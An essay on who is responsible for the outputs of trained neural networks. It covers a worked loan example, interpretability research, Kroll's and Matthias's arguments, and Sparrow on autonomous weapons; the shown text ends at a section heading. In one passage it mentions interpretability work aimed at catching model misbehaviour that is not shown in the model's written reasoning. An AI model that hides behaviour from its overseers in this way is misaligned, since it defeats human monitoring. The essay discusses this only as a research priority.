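# Responsibility for the outputs of deep learning systems that contain no readable rules

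## Background: a written rule, a trained network and the conditions of responsibility

Deep learning is a way of making software in which nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output. A programmer sets up a neural network, which is a large arithmetic formula full of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers on examples until the outputs are close to what the programmer wanted. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to drive cars, diagnose illnesses and select job applicants. Kiener (2022), in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, asks who is responsible when such a system hits a pedestrian or discriminates against an ethnic group. The question takes a different form for deep learning, because a trained network contains numbers where an ordinary program contains rules that somebody wrote.

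### One loan decision, made in two ways

Suppose a bank knows each applicant's yearly income and the number of payments they missed in the past year. An employee can write the bank's lending policy in three lines.

```
if income < 30,000 and missed_payments >= 2:
    decision = "refuse"
else: decision = "approve"
```

Ana earns 24,000 a year and has missed three payments, so the program returns a refusal. If she asks why, the employee can point to the first line of the program. If she asks why the number is 30,000 and not 20,000, the bank can find the person who typed it.

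Now let the bank use a neural network instead. A very small one has two inputs, two hidden units (hidden because they sit between input and output) and one output. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who developed deep learning, printed a network of this shape as an illustration in their review of the field, and added that the networks in real use have tens or hundreds of thousands of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. In the bank's network, a hidden unit turns any negative total into zero, and the output unit squeezes its total into a score between 0 and 1. The bank treats the score as the risk that the applicant will not repay, and refuses anyone above 0.5. With income in tens of thousands, and with weights invented for the purpose, the whole network looks like this:

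```
hidden 1 = max(0, -0.8 × income + 1.1 × missed + 0.5)
hidden 2 = max(0,  0.6 × income - 0.4 × missed + 0.2)
total    = 1.3 × hidden 1 - 0.9 × hidden 2 - 0.7
score    = 1 / (1 + e^(-total))
```

The network has nine weights, counting the three that are added on their own (0.5, 0.2 and −0.7). Ana's inputs are 2.4 and 3. Hidden unit 1 gives −1.92 + 3.30 + 0.50 = 1.88, and hidden unit 2 gives 1.44 − 1.20 + 0.20 = 0.44. The total is 1.3 × 1.88 − 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.7, or about 1.35. The last formula turns that into a score of 0.79, so the bank refuses her again.

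This time the employee has no comparable rule to point to. Neither the number 30,000 nor a requirement of two missed payments appears anywhere in the network. The only written condition left is the cut-off at 0.5, which applies only to the score. With nine weights, a patient person can still work out by algebra where the refusals begin, but the income threshold depends on the number of missed payments. The score crosses 0.5 at an income of about 32,500 for someone with three missed payments and about 21,200 for someone with two. So the program and the network agree about Ana but disagree about some other people. An applicant with an income of 31,000 and three missed payments gets a loan from the program and a refusal from the network. An applicant with an income of 24,000 and two missed payments is refused by the program but gets a loan from the network.

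LaCroix and Prince (2023), in *Deep Learning and Ethics*, hold that nobody can understand a network with billions of weights just by examining it. This leaves open whether other methods can read the network's internal variables.

European law makes roughly the same distinction as the loan example. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish AI systems from other software by their capability to infer how to produce outputs. The three-line program would therefore fall outside the Act. However, this distinction does not exactly match the one between written and learned systems, because the Commission also counts expert systems as AI, and these draw conclusions from knowledge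 that human specialists encoded.

### How training sets the weights

At a real bank, a training procedure would find numbers such as 1.1 and −0.4, using examples provided by the developer (the person or organisation that builds and trains the system). These examples might be the records of 10,000 past borrowers. The developer also picks a target, the thing to predict, which for the bank is whether an applicant will fail to repay. Each record carries a label, 1 for a borrower who failed to repay and 0 for one who repaid. The label may represent the target badly. For example, if staff entered a 1 for everyone who was ever ninety days late, some people who repaid in full carry a 1. The developer must also choose an objective, a single number that training pushes down or up. A common choice is the average squared difference between the network's output and the label.

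One step of training can be done by hand. Ben, a past borrower, earned 24,000, had missed two payments and failed to repay, so his label is 1. The network above gives him a score of 0.39, so his squared error is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37. For each weight, the procedure works out how that error would change if the weight rose a little. The weight that multiplies missed payments is 1.1. Raising it by 0.01 lowers Ben's error by about 0.0075, a rate of 0.75 per unit. The procedure moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error, by that rate times a step size the developer chose. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 1.1 to 1.175 and Ben's score rises from 0.39 to 0.44. Ana's score also rises, from 0.79 to 0.84, although this step did not use her record.

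In practice the procedure averages over a small batch of examples before each adjustment, then adjusts all the weights together. LeCun and colleagues describe how the developer repeats this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, over many batches until the average error stops falling. Backpropagation calculates how quickly the error changes as each weight changes, starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Afterwards the developer measures the network on a test set, made up of examples that training never used, to find out whether it also does well on new cases. In 2015 a typical system might already have had hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples to train them on.

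People have to decide how many layers a network has, how wide they are and which units connect to which, because training does not settle these things. De la Higuera and Iyer (2024) note in *Machine learning goes deep* that developers often find a good arrangement by experiment. A decision about the architecture, data, target, labels or objective is a design choice if the developer could have made it differently.

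The loan network uses supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples. The European Commission gives the example of a spam filter, which a developer trains on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam.

Unsupervised learning groups, compresses or generates data using examples that people have not labeled. Pharmaceutical companies use it to group chemical compounds and look for possible treatments among those that resemble existing drugs.

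Self-supervised learning is the branch of unsupervised learning in which the answers a model learns to predict come from the data itself. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text, and the text already contains that word.

Developers train a chatbot first by self-supervised learning on a very large body of text, then on human ratings of its answers and on written rules about how it should behave. They use the rules to produce or grade examples, and these examples change the weights as Ben's record did. The rules themselves do not end up inside the network as lines of program. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international scientific report of that name, describes developers as increasingly seeking their gains in this later stage of training.

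### What it takes to be responsible

Asking who is responsible for Ana's refusal involves more than asking who caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether they are morally responsible for it.

Holding someone responsible for an outcome usually starts with their causal contribution to it, which may be one of many. Over two years in the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and overconfidence among the causes, and reports that Leveson and Turner, who analysed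 the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person. People wrote the Therac-25's code, so the difficulty of assigning blame to one person is older than deep learning.

Most philosophers add two conditions. The person must have had suitable control over what happened (the control condition), and must have known, or should have known, what could happen (the knowledge condition). In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Duff (2009) illustrates both with a visitor who knocks over and breaks a Ming vase in somebody's hall. The visitor is not to blame if a child came rushing down the hall and knocked them into the vase, because they lacked control. The visitor is also not to blame if the owner had just put the vase behind the door that the visitor opened, because the visitor had no way of knowing it was there.

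Philosophers disagree about what control requires. One tradition requires that the person could have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza, in a 1998 book that shaped much of the later debate, instead require that the behaviour come from the person's own decision-making mechanism and that this mechanism respond to reasons, whether or not the person could have acted differently. A person may also have had control at an earlier point, before the harm became unavoidable. Duff imagines a driver whose steering suddenly fails and who cannot, at that moment, avoid hitting a parked car. The owner of the parked car may still blame the driver for never having had the steering checked.

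Whether a person meets the knowledge condition can also depend on what they did earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. On the usual view, it does not excuse him if the ignorance is his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the operating booklet unread or never looked at the warning sign above the button. Philosophers therefore usually require that the fall was reasonably foreseeable, even if John did not foresee it. A stricter view, which follows Zimmerman, traces all blame for ignorance back to an earlier moment when the person knowingly did wrong, which would excuse many people whom most of us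 blame.

Philosophers also disagree about how much John had to foresee. Some require a specific belief, that Mary might break her arm, while others require only the belief that someone might get hurt. The difference matters a lot for machines. Kiener points out that if the condition demands some specificity, knowing that autonomous cars sometimes hit people does not meet it.

Some theorists do not accept control and knowledge as the test of responsibility. They ask whether the harm reflects a person's character, judgment or regard for others, which may not require strict control or foresight. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to need someone to answer for it but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

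### Blameworthiness, answerability and liability

People use the word "responsible" for several relations, and one can hold without the others. One of these is blameworthiness. A person is blameworthy when it is fitting to blame them because of a fault. For example, a driver who hits a parked car because she was not watching the road is blameworthy.

Answerability means owing an explanation or justification to those affected, whether or not one was at fault. Duff gives the example of a driver who steers into a parked car because that is the only way to avoid a small boy who has run into the road. The car's owner is entitled to an explanation of the damage, and could fairly criticise a driver who shrugged and walked off. Once the owner has heard about the boy, however, there are no grounds for blaming the driver. On Duff's account, people must first answer for what they did, and they are to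 blame only if their answer is inadequate.

Philosophers disagree about how far answerability extends. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), applies it to a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck, without any negligence. Kiener argues that the driver owes the family an answer because he caused a harm that every driver has an obligation to guard against. Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, holds instead that a person is answerable only for what reflects his or her judgment, and the child's death does not reflect the driver's.

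Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Duff uses the word more broadly, to include being open to moral blame. Under section 3342 of the California Civil Code, which appears on the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Veterinary Public Health* page, the owner of a dog that bites someone in a public place must pay for the damage, whatever the owner knew about the dog's temper. This applies even to a first bite by a dog that has never growled and whose owner was careful.

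Lawyers call this strict liability. Most everyday accidents fall under fault liability, where the person who caused the injury pays only if he failed to take the care a reasonable person would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) gives blasting with dynamite as an example of strict liability and driving as an example of fault liability. Even fault liability does not match moral fault exactly, since a driver who does his best but falls short of the standard still has to pay. Criminal law often requires more than carelessness. In England, a defendant is guilty of criminal damage only if he intended the damage or realised that it might follow, so a visitor who carelessly breaks the Ming vase may have to explain himself to the owner and pay for it without having committed a crime.

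## What it means for a network's variables to have no symbolic interpretation

A variable has a symbolic interpretation if a person can state the concept or condition it stands for. In the loan network that refused Ana, the input `income` stands for yearly earnings, because that is what the bank enters there. Hidden unit 1 has no obvious interpretation. Its value rises with missed payments and falls with income, so somebody might call it "financial strain", but nobody at the bank defined such a quantity, and training did not require the unit to match an idea people already have.

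The statement that a trained network has no symbolic interpretation may mean that no person wrote the conditions on which it acts, that no single variable in it stands for a concept, or that no method could recover its conditions. People often confuse these claims, but they need different evidence, and only the third, if true, would mean that the network can never be read.

### The rule inside the loan network

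Almost by definition, no person wrote the condition in a trained network, because training sets the weights. People may still write conditions around the network, such as the bank's cut-off.

It doesn't follow that nobody can find out what the condition is. For the loan network, the algebra comes down to one line:

```
refuse if income < 11,330 × missed_payments - 1,460
```

Apart from rounding, this line makes the same decision as the network for every possible applicant. Anyone can read the rule, although no employee wrote it. Neither hidden unit contains it, because it appears only when the output unit combines the two.

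The algebra works here because the network is small. Each hidden unit is either on (a positive total) or off (zero), and within any one pattern of on and off units, the network computes a weighted sum. Two units have four patterns, but a hundred can have as many as 2^100, or about 10^30, so nobody could write out the rule for each one. To recover the conditions of a large network, researchers need a shorter description that is still accurate.

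*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on the history of this dispute, argues that the claim that people can't author a network quietly turned into the claim that they can't understand one. The essay compares a network to a compiled program, the file of machine code that a computer runs. That file also looks like meaningless numbers, but engineers can use a decompiler to turn it back into code a programmer can read. The essay acknowledges that somebody wrote the source of the compiled program, whereas the source of a network never existed as text. Anyone who builds a decompiler for networks therefore has no original to check the result against.

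### From *Perceptrons* to the weight matrix

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the mathematical limits of early neural networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In 1988 they added an epilogue, "The New Connectionism", about the networks that had since become popular again. According to *Reading Made-Up Minds*, they made a version of the complaint that a trained network stores knowledge as numbers with no visible meaning. Any computer can acquire behaviour by learning, but learning looks like the only way to put behaviour into a network, because nobody can see which numbers to write.

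The people who built these networks agreed that a single unit need not stand for anything, and many of them counted this as a strength. In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described "distributed representation", in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose, for example, that two units represent "pays late" as (1, 1) and "earns a lot" as (1, −1). The first unit is 1 in both cases, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. But the two units together fully represent both concepts, since half their sum gives the strength of "pays late" and half their difference gives the strength of "earns a lot".

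In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The inputs identified people only as separate individuals, but some hidden units came to track nationality and generation. Nobody had written those conditions into the network, but a person could still identify them there. Paul Smolensky was more cautious in 1988, arguing that only the numerical activity of a network's units accounts exactly for its behaviour, and that descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are approximations. If Smolensky is right, a condition that researchers recover from a network may be useful but will not account for all of its behaviour.

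*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) brought the contrast between rule-based systems and neural networks into the philosophical debate about responsibility. An expert system that diagnoses motor faults stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, which an engineer can inspect at any time and correct. A neural network, Matthias wrote, has only a possibly very large matrix of weights that nobody can interpret directly. The engineer can feed in test patterns and watch the outputs but can't look up what the network has stored or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has failed to store. This loss of oversight is one of his grounds for thinking that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what some learning machines do. Matthias attributed the opacity to the principles of the architecture itself, a claim researchers have since tested by trying to interpret the insides of networks.

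### How two variables can hold three concepts

In the example of the late payer and the high earner, two units held two concepts. Superposition is the storage of more concepts than there are variables. Suppose a network has two variables, which can be positive or negative, and has to keep track of three facts about an applicant. It can give each fact its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

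```
self-employed  = ( 1.0,  0.00)
student        = (-0.5,  0.87)
recently moved = (-0.5, -0.87)
```

For a student, the variables hold (−0.5, 0.87). A later unit can check for a fact by multiplying each variable by the matching number in that fact's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. The check for "student" gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The checks for the other two facts both give −0.5, which becomes zero. Together, the two variables therefore identify the applicant as a student and rule out the other two facts, although the first variable alone is −0.5 for both a student and someone who has recently moved.

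The packing causes interference when facts occur together. A self-employed student produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the check for each of those facts then gives only half its full value. If all three facts apply to an applicant, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same result as if none applied. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. A network with thousands of variables can hold far more directions than variables if each pair may overlap slightly, and the interference stays small as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

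### Recovering features and tracing circuits

Dictionary learning tries to undo this packing. A researcher records the values of a network's variables on many inputs. The researcher then looks for a list of directions, the dictionary, from which every record can be built by adding up just a few. In practice the search is done by a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to lower a score of roughly this form:

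```
score = (distance between the record and its reconstruction)²
        + penalty × (sum of the strengths used)
```

The strengths can't be negative. The self-employed student's record is (0.5, 0.87), and the combination that produces it with the smallest total strength is 1 for "self-employed" plus 1 for "student". Adding an equal amount of all three directions would leave the record unchanged, since they cancel, but would increase the total. The dictionary thus recovers both facts at nearly full strength, whereas the simple check gave half. It can't recover the facts about an applicant to whom all three apply, because that applicant's record is (0, 0), the same as if none applied.

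Researchers call the recovered directions features. Features have no names at first, so a person or a language model names each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess until someone changes the feature and checks the effect on the output. *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes a well-known case in which turning up a single feature made a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude insist that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

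A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, addressed this with a "replacement model", a copy of an 18-layer language model in which more readable components stand in for the layers of hidden units. On a given prompt, the researchers traced which features drove which others and drew the result as a graph from the input words to the output. The graph may misdescribe the original model, because the largest copy chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only 50% of prompts, according to the summary of *Circuit Tracing* in Knowledge Atlas. In a companion paper published there, the researchers wrote that their notion of what exactly a feature is "remains fuzzy".

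### Findings from 2026

A small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company presents as preliminary, shows how a readable label can mislead. Researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". The two responded to similar texts and favoured similar output words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

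The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the output words each feature favoured and the later features each one fed. So an auditor who finds a feature labelled "ethnicity" in a lending network can't conclude that it affected anyone's loan without suppressing it and checking whether the decision changes.

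Other researchers argue that dictionaries were unnecessary because the hidden units of language models, usually called neurons, are already readable. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, that examined each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these cases had one main function, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that researchers first cited as superposition, now believes they misinterpreted it. He thinks a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things has usually developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing".

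Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they were studying at each step, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. To test a description, they switched the neuron off, which made the model worse. They then had a second model guess from the description alone how strongly the neuron would have fired, and replaced the neuron's actual activity with those guesses. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore capture something real about what the neurons do, though not all of it. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

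In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Although a person could read any one of these neurons, nobody could follow all those needed for a single token.

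Neurons may have readable functions, but a researcher usually can't point to one neuron as the place where the network stores a given concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its function is easy to state, but the fact about the Gospel is not stored there. So for the purpose of finding a condition, it remains mostly true that no single variable stands for a concept.

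The least encouraging results come from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Using 1,000 examples of each task, they looked for the circuits (the sets of internal parts that produce a behaviour) behind six tasks in five language models. The tasks included addition and school science questions. When they divided the models into large parts, a typical example shared 88.6% of its circuit with the common circuit for its task. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, so the circuits consisted mostly of parts used across tasks. When they divided the models into single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but a typical example shared only 3.9% of its circuit with the common one.

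Li and Subramani also compared two standard methods of finding circuits. For the same task, 23% of the large parts picked by either method were picked by both. For two different tasks, one of the methods picked parts that overlapped by 56%. When an investigator looks for the parts of a model that do addition, the result may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

It is still unknown whether anyone could recover all of a large network's conditions. Researchers have recovered fragments and can change outputs by changing them, which is more than Matthias thought possible in 2004, but these results don't amount to a full account of a large model. Two leading teams have stopped making a full account their main goal. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey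 (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into readable components. It now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the cause. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency and don't include a finding that full decomposition is impossible.

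### A postcode in place of a written condition

Suppose the bank deletes ethnicity from its records before training, but leaves in the postcode. The city has two areas. Most people in North belong to an ethnic minority, and most people in South do not. The trained network refuses half of the applicants from North and a tenth of those from South. Within each area, it treats both groups alike. With invented numbers, a year of decisions looks like this:

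| Area | Minority applicants | Refused | Other applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| South | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Both | 900 | 410 (46%) | 1,100 | 190 (17%) |

The lending network contains no condition "if minority, refuse", and it never received anyone's ethnicity, but it may still have inferred it. Networks can pick up personal traits that nobody supplied. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes language models trained to translate another model's internal activity into ordinary text. The translations mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. A search of the lending network might likewise find a direction that tracks minority status, or it might show only that a North postcode raises the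 risk score, but the same 410 people are refused in either case.

The same puzzle can arise without a neural network. An employee could write a readable line of code that adds 0.3 to the risk score of anyone from North without mentioning ethnicity. American lenders once did much the same with maps, a practice known as redlining. If the absence of a condition that mentions ethnicity excused a bank that uses a network, it would also excuse a bank that uses a map.

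A written rule such as "if minority, refuse" would be evidence that whoever wrote it meant to turn away minority applicants. Without such a rule, the bank's critics lack their best evidence of intent, and so perhaps their ground for the most serious kind of blame. They can still ask why the bank kept postcode as an input and whether anyone counted the refusals. The applicants' complaint about how the bank treated them hardly depends on whether anyone wrote such a rule.

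The bank could answer that it treated nobody as a member of a minority. Two neighbours in North with the same finances get the same decision, and perhaps people in North really do repay less often. This is a serious reply, and a correlation alone neither refutes nor proves it. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) discusses a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Good clothes may correlate with a good income, but wearing them does not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll argues that a proper review should reject the model. The same objection can be raised against using a postcode. The bank has to show that the postcode measures something about the applicant's ability to repay, and not just who their neighbours are.

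Kroll's other example is COMPAS, a risk score that American officials consult when making decisions about bail. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this gap follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates between the two groups and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The gap could arise without any condition about race. A designer could state the requirement about scores in a sentence, and could have weighed it against other requirements.

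The choice of test also matters. *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out that anyone with access to a model can rerun a case with a single detail changed, which nobody can do with a human judge. In the bank's network, changing an applicant's name would reveal nothing, because the network ignores names, but changing the postcode from North to South would turn some refusals into approvals. Compiling the table above requires no access to the network's insides, only the decisions and some record or estimate of who the applicants were.

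### Kroll's argument that opacity is a choice

Kroll's argument centers on how much the bank can learn without reading a single weight. Kroll starts from the fact that people build software for a purpose, and that whoever puts it to use has decided, at least informally, that it is good enough. Others can examine the reasons for that decision by asking what the system was for, who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the result. They can also measure the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens to people afterwards. If the bank can provide neither reasons nor measurements, it either failed to keep records and run tests or won't share what it has. Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that opacity comes from the choices and power of those who control the system. Kroll calls it "malpractice" to apply learning methods to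 data without asking what the results should capture.

Kroll accepts that learned systems are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, and that an audit isn't guaranteed to uncover how a system works. But he thinks mechanism is mostly the wrong thing to ask about. Explanations of it can turn into "just-so" stories that make a bad system look reasonable, and the two "green" features support this warning. He also thinks complexity is no excuse, since the systems that fly aircraft are complex and their makers still give firm guarantees about them. He would rather the law require companies to state their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking a system adequate than require them to explain every output.

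The best objection to Kroll is that some opacity remains even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic builds its own models, has full access to them and employs a team to interpret them. Yet the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". An imbalance of power between Anthropic and the public doesn't explain why Anthropic itself doesn't know. Kroll could reply that the company still chose to train and release the models. That is true, but it shows only that people could have declined to use a system they didn't understand, and leaves open whether they could have understood it.

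Good statistics don't fully settle who is responsible for a particular error. Matthias remarks in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a given elevator makes no errors. Kroll has a fair answer for the lending network, which has one narrow purpose and a short list of inputs. The bank can rerun any refused application with a different postcode and tell the applicant what difference it made. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, and its developer can test only a tiny fraction of what people will type. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of the work happens internally. Kroll's claim that the barrier to understanding is "illusory" is therefore convincing for the bank but much less so for the chatbot. His demand for reasons still applies in both cases,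 because a developer who releases a system that nobody can fully read has still judged it fit for release.

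## The argument from lost control and the argument from design choices

A developer may have excellent reasons for releasing a system and still have no idea how it will treat a particular person a year later. Matthias based his argument on this ignorance.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what they will do. An operator who uses a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something outside the manual. The same applies to a candle, whose manual is common knowledge. People who burn down their own house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. In each case, responsibility goes to whoever had control. Matthias argues that a learning machine leaves neither the manufacturer nor the operator with enough control.

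### The argument in steps

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had suitable control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine can neither read what it has learned nor predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. So the maker lacks control over what it does.
4. The operator can't read, predict or properly supervise it either, and so lacks control too.
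5. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

People already accept this conclusion in some cases. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. According to Matthias, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He expects learning machines to make such cases common. He also thinks people won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

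His clearest example is an elevator system in an office tower. It uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Because it keeps learning after installation, it can learn to keep idle elevators on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and to stop doing so afterwards. One day it leaves an executive waiting there for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs somebody a lot of money. The manufacturer never chose the settings that led to this wait. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but a system that learns by trial and error will make mistakes before then.

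The elevator supports Matthias's argument better than the loan network does. The bank's weights stopped changing when training ended, so the bank could test as many invented applicants as it liked on the exact network it was going to use. The elevator's system continued to change in use, so its manufacturer could test only an earlier version than the one that left the executive waiting.

### The choices inside the examples

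Matthias also describes a program that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. The program very rarely misses a cancer, but its makers took much less care to prevent false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may face serious distress and expense, and no local expert could have checked the result. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't responsible either, as long as the program's limitations were clear beforehand.

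In a footnote, he explains that the program tends to err towards false alarms because the programmer "(correctly) decided to shift the probability of an error" that way, since false alarms are less dangerous than missed cancers. This design choice can have large effects. In the system he cites, several networks examine each cell, and the first stage passes a cell as normal only if they all agree. Suppose five networks each miss 10% of cancer cells and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones, and their mistakes are independent. Under the unanimity rule, the first stage misses one cancer cell in 100,000 but flags 41% of healthy cells. If a majority vote decided instead, both error rates would be about 0.9%. Real networks tend to share mistakes, so the actual difference would be smaller. Developers can also penalize one kind of error more heavily than the other during training.

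The programmer therefore expected false alarms and had a good deal of control over how common they would be. Matthias's defence of the programmer, that a false alarm does less harm than a missed cancer, is really a justification, and probably a good one. But giving a justification is a way of answering for what one did, as Duff's driver does when he tells the car's owner about the boy in the road. So this example doesn't show that a lack of control leaves nobody to answer.

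The elevator involves a choice of the same sort, though Matthias doesn't discuss it. The system in his example aims for the lowest overall waiting time. Elevator engineers also commonly use the sum of the squared waits, which penalises long waits much more heavily. With invented figures for 100 passengers, the two objectives favour different systems:

| System | Average wait (seconds) | Average squared wait |
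|---|---|---|
| 99 people wait 20 seconds, one waits 30 minutes | 37.8 | 32,796 |
| Everyone waits 40 seconds | 40 | 1,600 |

A manufacturer that chooses the average wait as the objective prefers the system that abandons one passenger. This doesn't prove that the objective caused the executive's wait, which may have been one of the mistakes the system makes while learning. But Matthias writes that the creator of such a system "must explicitly permit" these mistakes, and permitting them is a decision. Matthias also concedes, in another footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers.

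### A weapon that chooses its own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. If its programmers warned that it might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly for Sparrow, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer if the weapon really chose its own target. The only remaining candidate is the machine, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish it, because punishment requires an offender who can suffer.

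Unlike Matthias, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because he thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Sparrow distinguishes unpredictability from autonomy. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do, he allows that using it may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible when they do. Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap is about machines that act on something like their own beliefs and desires. The loan network has nothing like beliefs or desires, so his argument does little to excuse a bank that uses it. Matthias relies mainly on unpredictability, which Sparrow thinks may not be enough to excuse the officer.

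Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses the same comparison against him. If an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, although he couldn't control what the child did. Among other critics, Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank check. This would give the victims' relatives someone to hold accountable, but it is hard to see how signing could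 put a person at fault for a choice the machine makes later.

### Does responsibility always need control?

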